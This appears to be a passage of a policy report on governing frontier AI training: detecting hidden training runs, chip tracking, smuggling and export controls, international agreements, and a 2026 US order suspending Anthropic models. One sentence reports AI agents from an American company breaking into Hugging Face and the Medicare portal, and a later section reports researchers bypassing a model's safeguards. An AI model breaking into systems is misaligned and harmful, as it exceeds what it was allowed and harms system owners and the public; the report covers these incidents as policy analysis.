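Baker and colleagues point out that whistleblowing, unlike satellite monitoring, could still expose a secret training run if a developer divided its chips among many small sites. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes secure and anonymous channels for reporting secret projects, as well as sting operations against researchers willing to join one. It also warns that covert AI research seems harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes, because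 its only inputs with a notable physical footprint are data centres and chips.

### Keeping track of chips

A government could also track chips from the factory. Sellers would report the serial number and buyer of every advanced chip, and inspectors would check whether a sample of them were where the register listed them. This is fairly practical for new chips because few companies make them, but it is harder for the millions already in use.

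Epoch AI has come closest to a public register of chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A million H100s could perform 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. This is a rough ceiling on the size of a hidden project, because the missing chips probably have many owners.

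The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has proposed an agreement between the United States and China, is more optimistic. It estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Most are in enormous data centres, and sales records would help to locate the rest. But the remaining 1.5% of 20.2 million chips is about 300,000. If one project controlled them all, it could perform about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, nearly twice the estimated training compute of Grok 4. A comment in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* gives a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, before allowing for the chance of detection. Nobody has tested these forecasts by carrying out such a search.

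Location verification would make a register harder to cheat. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it and sends back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that completes the round trip within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 km away. The owner can make a chip appear farther away by delaying the answer, but can't make it appear nearer. Measurements from several servers narrow down the chip's location.

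The method doesn't require a site visit, but it gives only a rough location. It fails if someone extracts the chip's key, because another machine could then answer in the chip's place. It also doesn't show what the chip is computing. According to Lau and colleagues, Nvidia has announced that it will require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are. Some lawmakers want the annual defence bill to include parts of the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips.

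Other proposals would build more control into the chip. Under offline licensing, a chip would work only while it held a valid digital licence, which an authority would renew periodically. An undeclared chip would stop working when its licence ran out. Designers could also limit how fast a chip exchanges data with chips outside a small group, making it less useful for large training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that older chips lack the built-in security these controls need.

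### What cloud companies know

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that these companies carry out know-your-customer checks, like those banks use against money laundering. A cloud company would identify who is renting a large amount of compute, keep records and report customers whose use exceeds a threshold. The US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule for foreign customers in January 2024.

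These checks identify customers but don't show what they are doing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes that cloud companies also keep records of large workloads and help verify what customers report. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours, which a provider could hardly overlook. However, a customer could rent from several companies, so a regulator would have to combine their records. The checks also don't cover developers such as xAI and Google that train in their own data centres.

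Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain why this would work less well between governments. A large training run stands out because it occupies thousands of chips for many days. But a state that controls all its data centres is in effect a single customer, and it can present one big job as many small ones. They think the pattern of network traffic between chips might help to distinguish training from inference, but traffic within a server may look much the same in both.

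### Telling training from other work

A chip's power use can show whether it is training a model. In training, unlike in ordinary inference, the chip repeatedly updates the model's parameters, and each update causes a brief dip in power use.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) look for such patterns in nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including temperature, memory use and power. Their system takes the readings once a second, without slowing the chip or needing access to code, parameters or data. But the operator's own software supplies the readings, so a dishonest operator could forge them.

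*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) avoids this problem with a probe clamped around the power cable of an H200 chip. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 17 language models and 25 other kinds of computing, then tested their classifier on models left out of its training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) uses a similar probe but records only the permitted work and raises an alarm when the current differs from those recordings. With this method, an inspector doesn't have to anticipate every way of disguising training.

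It isn't practical to put a probe on every chip in the world. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes a meter on the power supply to a whole data centre. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. This makes power demand rise and fall in a rhythm that the meter can track even if it drifts.

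| Study | What it measures | Training without disguise | Training in disguise | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Readings from the chip's software | 98% accuracy | 43% detected in the hardest case | Operator can forge the readings |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected in the hardest case; at least 98% with an extra test | One chip |
| Kimpson | Current to one chip, compared with permitted work | At least 99.9% of five-second samples detected | All 188 hidden episodes detected | One chip; relies on an honest reference recording |
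| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a whole data centre | At least 96% of five-minute samples detected | At least 87% of runs detected within a day | Simulated data |

The results are encouraging but come from small tests. Gargiulo and Kulp used models with up to 21 billion parameters. Kimpson and colleagues used one with 168 million and simulated their data-centre measurements because they had no real ones. Other machines with a similar rhythm would also set off their detector.

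Even a low rate of false alarms becomes a problem across many chips. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip. At the same rate, 32,000 chips would produce about 3,600 false alarms an hour. An inspector could ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips changing behaviour together, because a large run uses thousands at once. This method would need its own tests.

Kimpson's method can miss secret training if the operator was already secretly training a model while the inspector recorded the permitted work. The monitor may then have learned to treat training as normal.

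Disguising a training run slows it down or requires more compute. The methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tried cut training speed by 28% to 69%. In small experiments by Kimpson and colleagues, the most effective disguise needed 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model. At that rate, a developer whose run would otherwise take 32,000 chips would need about 62,000 to 118,000 to finish in the same time, and a site that large would be much easier to see from above.

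Changes in how developers train could weaken all these methods. Reasoning models spend much of their later training generating answers, which looks like inference. The only training that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded was fine-tuning on existing text, so the accuracy they reported may not carry over to reasoning models.

### Shavit's scheme for checking declared runs

A power meter might show that a chip is training something, but not whether the run exceeds the threshold or follows the rules. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for inspectors to check both without free access to a developer's secrets.

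While a model is training, software built into each chip occasionally takes a snapshot of the parameters in the chip's memory. The chip stores a hash of the snapshot, which is a short code computed from it. Anyone who has the parameters can check that they match the hash, but nobody can recover the parameters from the hash.

The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the training data, the settings and copies of the partly trained model. Inspectors later choose some chips and read their logs. For each hash in the logs, the developer has to identify the run that produced it and supply the record of that run.

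A dishonest developer might invent a record of a small, permitted run. To catch this, inspectors repeat a few short parts of the training. For each part, they start from a saved copy of the model, use the recorded data and settings, and check that the result matches the next saved copy. This takes much less computation than training the whole model again. They can also calculate the total compute from the record and compare it with the threshold.

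Inspectors don't need to examine every chip. If a hidden run used a fraction f of the registered chips and the inspectors chose n at random, their chance of picking at least one from the run would be

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

In a country with 3.2 million registered chips, a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s would use about 1% of them. Inspectors who checked 230 chips at random would have a 90% chance of finding at least one from the run. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, they would have to check about 2,300 for the same chance. These figures assume that every chip in the run has a snapshot in its log and that the developer cannot erase the snapshots.

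The chips in a secret data centre would never be in the sample, so Shavit's scheme also needs a register. He would monitor the supply chain to stop anyone from collecting a large number of untracked chips. Consumer devices would be exempt.

Parts of the scheme remain unsolved. Engineers would have to make the logging software very hard to alter, even for an owner who physically possesses the chip. Inspectors would also need a reliable way to tell a true training record from a forged one, which Shavit presents as a new version of an open research problem. Repeated calculations on many chips can differ slightly because of rounding, so inspectors would have to allow small discrepancies without making forgery too easy. Kimpson and colleagues prefer external meters because logs on the chip require inspectors to trust hardware that the operator controls.

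### Training across many small sites

Satellite searches rely on developers putting their chips in one place. Developers prefer to do this because chips in the same building can exchange data quickly. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer and exchange less data when they combine their results. *Import AI 398* (Clark, 2025) describes DeepMind research that cut the required network capacity about a hundredfold.

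The largest public examples of models trained over the internet are still well below the frontier. Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. That comes to about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth of the European threshold.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, used a computer model to estimate the cost of larger runs. Over ordinary internet connections, a run equivalent to 10²⁵ FLOP in one data centre would cost about three times as much as the data-centre run. Efficiency losses grew with the size of the run, mainly because many separately trained copies of a model drift apart and combine badly. Small sites also have too little memory to train a model of the best size. Taking this into account, a run that nominally matched 10²⁶ FLOP would produce a model only as good as one trained efficiently in a single data centre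 with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Rahman nevertheless concludes that distributed training is a serious problem for rules based on compute, and he expects the methods to improve. Satellites might not find any of the sites, and an inspector who found one might be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger run. He recommends protecting whistleblowers, examining company accounts, and registering smaller clusters, with a threshold for memory as well as speed. He also recommends tracking chips, which a developer has to buy wherever it puts them.

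### How much inspectors would learn

A satellite image or an electricity bill shows little that a developer would mind sharing. Checks on what runs inside a data centre are more intrusive, because they could expose the developer's most valuable secrets and its customers' private data.

Power measurements can expose secrets about a model. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that used physical signals from chips to recover the design and parameters of neural networks. Other researchers have reconstructed users' text from the activity of mixture-of-experts models. A probe that takes millions of readings a second could therefore help an inspector steal a model. The meter that Kimpson and colleagues propose should reveal much less, because it needs only two readings a second and covers a whole building. But it can show only that something with a power pattern like that of training is running.

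Network taps, which intercept traffic between servers or between chips and their users, could give inspectors much more information. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) says the taps must cover almost all communication to be effective. That traffic would include users' conversations with the models. Encryption and automatic filters could protect some of it, but users would have to trust whoever ran the system.

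Shavit's hashes reveal almost nothing, but inspectors need the actual data and parameters to repeat part of a training run. Developers would want them to do this on isolated computers that both sides trusted. An American company might let its own government's inspectors do this but refuse Chinese inspectors, who would be working for the government of its main rivals.

How much intrusion is worthwhile depends on the rule. To enforce a notification duty on the handful of American companies at the frontier, the government can rely mostly on their own reports, backed by fines, cloud records and whistleblowers, because it already knows who they are and where most of their large data centres are. A ban gives developers more reason to cheat, and rival states that sign a treaty cannot simply trust each other's reports. Both a ban and a treaty would therefore need inspectors or meters inside data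 centres.

Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that governments could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Koopmanschap and Barten are also fairly confident about monitoring known sites, since inspectors can cut the power to a data centre if they cannot tell what it is being used for. But they expect that as the compute threshold falls, the search for unknown sites will be the first part of monitoring to fail.

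## Can the rules reach developers abroad and those who evade them?

A government may know about a training run and still have no power over the people running it, because they work abroad or get chips through front companies. The United States has the most experience of this problem. Since October 2022 it has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, where buyers have had strong reasons to evade the restrictions.

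### What chip controls regulate

Export controls restrict who may have advanced chips, whereas a licence to train restricts what someone may do with them. An American company can buy 100,000 chips and train any model it likes. A Chinese hospital would need the US government's permission to buy the same chips, even if it only wanted to read X-rays. The controls aim to preserve American military and technological advantages rather than to make models safer. But a licensing law would need much of the same system, including a definition of the chips that matter, sellers who check their customers, and officials who investigate when records don't match.

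The export controls came closer to regulating training itself in May 2025, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued guidance on models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. An exporter may need a licence if it knows that a foreign cloud company will use its chips to train such a model for a Chinese customer, as Swanson (2025) explains in *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule, Issues Targeted Guidance*. The requirement depends on the customer and the purpose, so it might apply to a small model but not to a huge one.

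Chip controls are harder to enforce than a domestic licence would be. Reselling controlled chips is legal inside China, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out, so American investigators can expect little help from Chinese police. A domestic licensing authority would deal mainly with a few well-known companies that it could inspect and fine. The record of chip smuggling is therefore a better guide to what would happen if a government tried to stop training in a country that had not agreed to its rules than to how well a domestic licence would work.

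### The Diffusion Rule and the H200 licences

In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for exports of advanced chips worldwide. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, it sorted countries into tiers, with 18 in the most trusted one, and limited how many chips others could receive. It also controlled exports of the parameters of the most advanced models. A customer could still buy roughly 1,700 advanced chips a year without a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). That many H100s could perform about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, half the EU's threshold.

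Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule, saying it burdened industry, strained relations with countries in the second tier and "stifled American innovation". The older controls on China remained. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so nobody knows whether worldwide licensing of chips would have worked.

The government also repeatedly changed its rules on which chips China could buy. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. It lifted that restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the H20. In December the administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200.

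Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. If each chip matched an H100, the approved chips could have performed about 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, more than five times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. Officials probably approved more computing power in these few months than smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

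### How many chips reached China anyway

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. That was about a third of China's AI computing power but only 3% of the world's. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. One started from indictments and news reports, which together allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. Epoch AI reduced this total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators and journalists detect about 25% of diverted chips, so it counted each detected chip as four. But it thought the detection rate could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, which would mean counting each detected chip as ten at the lowest rate and 1.25 at the highest.

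In the other method, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might handle in a year. Both numbers are uncertain, so it assumed ranges of 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and about 200 to 12,000 chips per seller. The median estimate was 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the first method.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives a median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024. Epoch AI's figure for the same year is 169,000, but the agreement is weak confirmation because Epoch AI took much of its second method from CNAS. Customs records are more independent evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling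 would explain the difference, although customs records can disagree for innocent reasons.

Together, 660,000 H100s could perform about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. But the chips went to many buyers, and one seller described typical orders of 200 or 300, too few to train a model above any threshold in American or European law. Performing 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days takes about 32,000 H100s. Only the two largest diversion cases on Epoch AI's list involved that much computing power, and they account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total. The next largest involved about 10,000 H100s, enough for 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time.

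An authority that wants to prevent only the very largest training runs could concentrate on a few big buyers, but enforcing a threshold near the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP would mean stopping much smaller traders too. Undetected smuggling may involve smaller deals than the known cases, since those are probably easier to hide.

### How long enforcement took

The larger of the two cases concerns Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors accuse several of its employees of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company that sent many of them on to China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 would equal some 111,000 H100s in computing power, because most are newer models. Some may never have gone to China, and Epoch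 AI says it is possible that none did.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the US government has charged 17 people in six other smuggling investigations but has announced no charges against Megaspeed.

MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* gives the official timeline. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, its agents visited Megaspeed with the Singapore police, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company. But the department did not put Megaspeed on its Entity List until 23 November 2026. Suppliers need a licence to sell controlled American technology to companies on that list. The 17 months between the visit and the listing were long enough for five consecutive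 90-day training runs.

Even then, officials and critics disagreed about what the listing covered. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noted that it omitted the usual wording on foreign-made goods that contain American technology. BIS replied that any sale of advanced AI chips to Megaspeed was now unlawful, wherever the chips were made (Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*).

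Part of the delay may have been political. Head Topics' *US adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist over Nvidia AI chip diversion probe* relays a Reuters report from June that the government had held back from listing more than 100 other companies it considered security risks, to avoid tension with Beijing. Better detection would not help if officials are unwilling to act on what they find.

BIS was also short of money. CNAS found that its enforcement budget had fallen in real terms, even though the agency had taken on new controls on Russia and on AI chips in 2022. Smugglers probably made about $140 million from three reported cases, more than double BIS's annual enforcement budget of roughly $55 million. The agency's whole budget was $191 million, and the servers in the Supermicro case were worth about 13 times that. The White House asked Congress to raise the budget to $313 million for 2026.

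Researchers who study chip smuggling want companies to do more to prevent it. CNAS proposes that companies notify BIS whenever a controlled chip is exported or changes hands, and that whistleblowers receive a share of any fine. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes that the government certify distributors and require them to use approved shippers, and that chips carry tags so they can be traced. These measures would make it harder to smuggle chips through a front company, but they would not affect a customer who leaves the chips abroad and uses them remotely from China.

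### When the customer rents the chips

A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia never possesses them. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but the rule didn't expressly mention renting. BIS had also advised that its regulations didn't cover providing computing power as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Many companies therefore concluded that renting was lawful.

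Renting chips became common among Chinese developers. Dylan Patel, a chip analyst, said in January 2025 that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud businesses (ChinaTalk, *EMERGENCY EDITION*). In a smaller case that year, four engineers flew hard drives full of training data from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur, where their employer had rented 300 servers. The servers held at most 2,400 Nvidia processors (Shilov, *Malaysia investigates Chinese use of Nvidia-powered servers in the country*). Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out rented chips, so Chinese developers have had access to more computing power than it suggests.

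On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule to close this gap, and it took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a foreign data centre that gives companies from China or some other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". BIS works this out from a chip's peak speed and the number of bits in each operation. National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s, at 15,832 units each, exceed the limit.

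BIS set this limit on the rate of computing, whereas the AI Act and the American state laws count the total computation used in training. At 40% of their peak speed, 758 H100s could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days and just under 10²⁵ in a year. The rule therefore covers customers who could not cross the EU's threshold within a year, and customers who never train a model.

Exporters must obtain the data centre's own records of whom it serves and who owns those companies. If the data centre refuses, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation. The rule also covers chips already in place, so a data centre that provides computing power above the limit must get a licence by mid-February 2027 to continue. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule applies when someone else uses the chips to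 train a model for a Chinese company, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid the rule by hiring an Indonesian one to do the training.

The rule's text still leaves out data centres in the United States, since chips that stay in the country have not been exported. It also exempts data centres that provide computing power only for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that suggest products in online shops. An exporter must report such an arrangement but may be unable to confirm how the chips are used, and a dishonest customer could train a language model on them at night. The limit applies to each data centre, or to several that share work, so a customer might rent less than the limit from each of several unconnected companies. If the customer combined the chips for one training run, the data centres might count as linked, but the sellers might not know.

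A court might also reject part of the rule. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale doubts that BIS has clear authority to regulate computing services. The agency had supported a bill to give it that power, but Congress did not pass it. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered data centres whose main user is a Chinese company, and has invited violators to report themselves. Companies that relied on its earlier advice could object strongly.

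The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States and its suppliers file monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates. The Commerce Department has threatened to restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). American influence over these countries depends on how much they want American chips and trade. Shortly before BIS released the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said that the country's data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

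### The chip bills in Congress

Congress may soon add three sets of chip controls to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The House passed its version in July 2026, and the Senate's version includes all three (The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026)).

| Measure | What it would do | Gap it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation; restrict Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres | Changes in licensing policy; renting |
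| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips | Smuggling |
| Match Act | Press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, then impose American controls if needed | China's own chip production |

The three measures passed their main obstacle on 3 December. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent the negotiators needed, agreed that day to include them in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The leaders had not yet published the final text, both chambers still had to vote on it, and the White House could seek late changes. In 2025 the White House supported Nvidia's successful campaign to remove a similar measure, which would have let American customers buy AI chips before Chinese customers. But Congress has passed a defence bill every year for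 half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law.

Eastland reports that the Overwatch ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues, writing a few days earlier, described it as permanent. If the ban is temporary, a later administration could again allow sales on the scale of the H200 approvals.

None of these measures would limit what an approved buyer trains. They could make a compute-based licence easier to enforce, because an authority could use location records to find undeclared chips. But the authority would need a separate law to act against an American company that trained a dangerous model on legally bought chips.

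### Reaching foreign developers through the market

A country can also regulate foreign developers by setting conditions for access to its customers. The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based or trained the model. A developer outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative there. The European Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply or remove its model from the market.

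Rules tied to market access work when the developer needs the market. Suppose a company has worldwide sales of €10 billion, of which €1.5 billion comes from Europe. If it refused to run tests costing €50 million, it could be fined up to €300 million and lose all its European sales, so it would probably pay for the tests. A company with European sales of €20 million might leave instead. Europeans would then lose access to its model, but the company could keep training and using it elsewhere, and if the model escaped during internal testing in California, it could still break into a computer in Paris.

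Open-weight models weaken this approach further. A foreign laboratory with no European office, customers or bank account might put a model's parameters on a website for free. The Commission could fine the laboratory but might be unable to collect the money. It could press the website to remove the file, but copies would remain in circulation.

The businesses that use such a model are easier to reach. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that builds the model into a product for the European market counts as its provider if the original developer has clearly excluded Europe. A bank or software firm would therefore have reason to avoid a model whose developer had not done the required work. This rule would not stop a criminal who runs the model at home, and neither would chip controls, since running a small open model takes only a few processors.

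A compute threshold can also exclude foreign open-weight models. For instance, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B falls just below the EU's threshold, so the AI Act does not presume that it poses systemic risk.

### What an international agreement would need

Governments could instead agree to apply the same limits to developers in their own countries. The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, has drafted such an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and require monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

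Countries would need to agree on thresholds, because a developer could otherwise move to the country with the most lenient threshold. They would also need to agree on which stages of training count. A joint body would need the power to lower the thresholds as algorithms improve, without waiting for every parliament to ratify a new treaty.

MIRI's draft would require owners to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to a declared site, where inspectors could monitor it. The limit on cluster size is low because the limit on training is low. A 90-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 320 H100s, which is probably too few for satellites to find and only about one in 2,000 of the chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers took to China. If China joined, its government could search for those chips, with much better access to the grey market than American investigators have had. The agreement would still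 depend on how thoroughly each government searched its own territory.

Inspectors would need the right to enter sites promptly, as well as instruments. If they had to give 30 days' notice, a 90-day training run could be a third complete before they arrived, and the operator would have time to hide the evidence. Governments are unlikely to allow immediate entry to every military building. The verification work by Baker and colleagues and by the Oxford Martin School deals largely with data centres, and it offers more hope for checking declared sites than for finding secret ones. MIRI's draft would also prohibit some AI research. That ban would be harder to verify because the research may need only a few people and a small computer.

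The parties would also have to decide in advance how to respond to a violation. MIRI's draft allows measures ranging from trade restrictions and sanctions to sabotage and, in the extreme, military force against a data centre. A threat of force might deter a government from cheating, but carrying it out would be very dangerous if the evidence were mistaken. Lesser penalties are less risky, but governments tend to put other interests ahead of them, as the reported delay in blacklisting Chinese companies suggests. Agreed deadlines for investigating and responding would make it harder for a government to ignore a violation for the sake of a trade deal.

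Current diplomacy is far from this. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Such a channel could help if an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other, because officials could explain that nobody had ordered the attack. It could also let technical experts discuss verification. It does not require either government to limit training or admit inspectors.

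MIRI's team acknowledges that the political will for its proposed agreement does not yet exist. The chip bills make such an agreement harder to reach in some ways, since China regards American export controls as hostile. They could also give the United States something to offer, if it were willing to relax the controls in return for inspections.

### Whether limits give rivals the lead

The most common objection to unilateral rules is that they hold back the country that adopts them while its rivals continue. People who apply this objection to chip exports argue that controls encourage China to build its own industry. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the chip bills to a 1998 law he voted for, which treated American commercial satellites as munitions. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, and the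 American industry suffered. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

The satellite case suggests that buyers look for other suppliers when exports are restricted. But export controls did not necessarily cause Huawei's growth, because China's government has also promoted domestic chips. When the United States allowed sales of the H20 again in 2025, China restricted imports. Selling more American chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on them only if Beijing let those developers buy the chips.

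The number of chips is also a poor guide to what they can train. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that frontier training on Huawei's chips was difficult because defect rates were high and many developers shared the supply. Its figures date from 2025, and Huawei's output has grown since. Demand for smuggled and rented Nvidia chips suggests that Chinese developers still preferred Nvidia's chips at the time. CNAS counted 22 notable models that were developed only in China by early 2025 and whose hardware was public. Only two of them had used Chinese chips.

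The objection also applies to licences for American developers, and its strength depends on whether the licence holds up training or only release. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead and each licence takes three months. If they can keep working during the review, a licence to release delays every model by three months, so their lead in released models falls to five months and stays there. If training has to stop for three months in every generation, the lead falls to five months, then two, and then disappears. A licence to train could therefore be much more damaging than a licence to release, unless developers could do other useful work during the wait.

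Supporters of licensing reply that chip controls can protect the American lead while a domestic authority examines new models. If controls slow a rival by a year, a three-month review uses up only part of the time gained. Rivals also distil American models, so an American delay would partly delay them too. This reply is weaker if rivals can rent or smuggle chips in large numbers, or need fewer chips because their algorithms have improved.

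A lead in AI also doesn't protect a country from its own models. Agents from an American company broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, and a larger lead over China would have prevented neither incident. People who mainly fear such accidents have reason to give up some of the lead for better containment, while those who mainly fear that a hostile government will have the most capable AI have reason to refuse unless that government accepts the same limits. An agreement between the countries could satisfy both groups, but only if each country could detect cheating before the other gained a decisive advantage.

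## What happens when a government controls which models are released?

The United States has no law that requires a licence to release an AI model, but in June 2026 its government blocked two of Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to hold back one of its models. China has required approval for public AI services since 2023. These cases, and older licensing systems for medicines, reactors and aircraft, give some evidence of the drawbacks of government control over releases and who benefits from it.

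### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains.

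The order came after researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, defending the order, said the technique made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

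Anthropic gave a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, but said that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If that is right, blocking Fable 5 took nothing away from attackers. However, Anthropic ran the test itself, and the government gave no technical details in its letter to compare with the results.

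On 26 June the department let about 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic also promised officials more access to its most advanced models before release.

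Some of the order's harmful effects continued after it ended. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users complained of refusals even to basic biology questions.

### Whether the order was lawful

The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for certain exports. Such a letter takes effect at once and requires no public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says officials have sent such letters fairly regularly to control chip sales to China, but that this order was unprecedented in its breadth.

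Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. But the order applied to foreigners of every nationality, whatever they wanted the model for.

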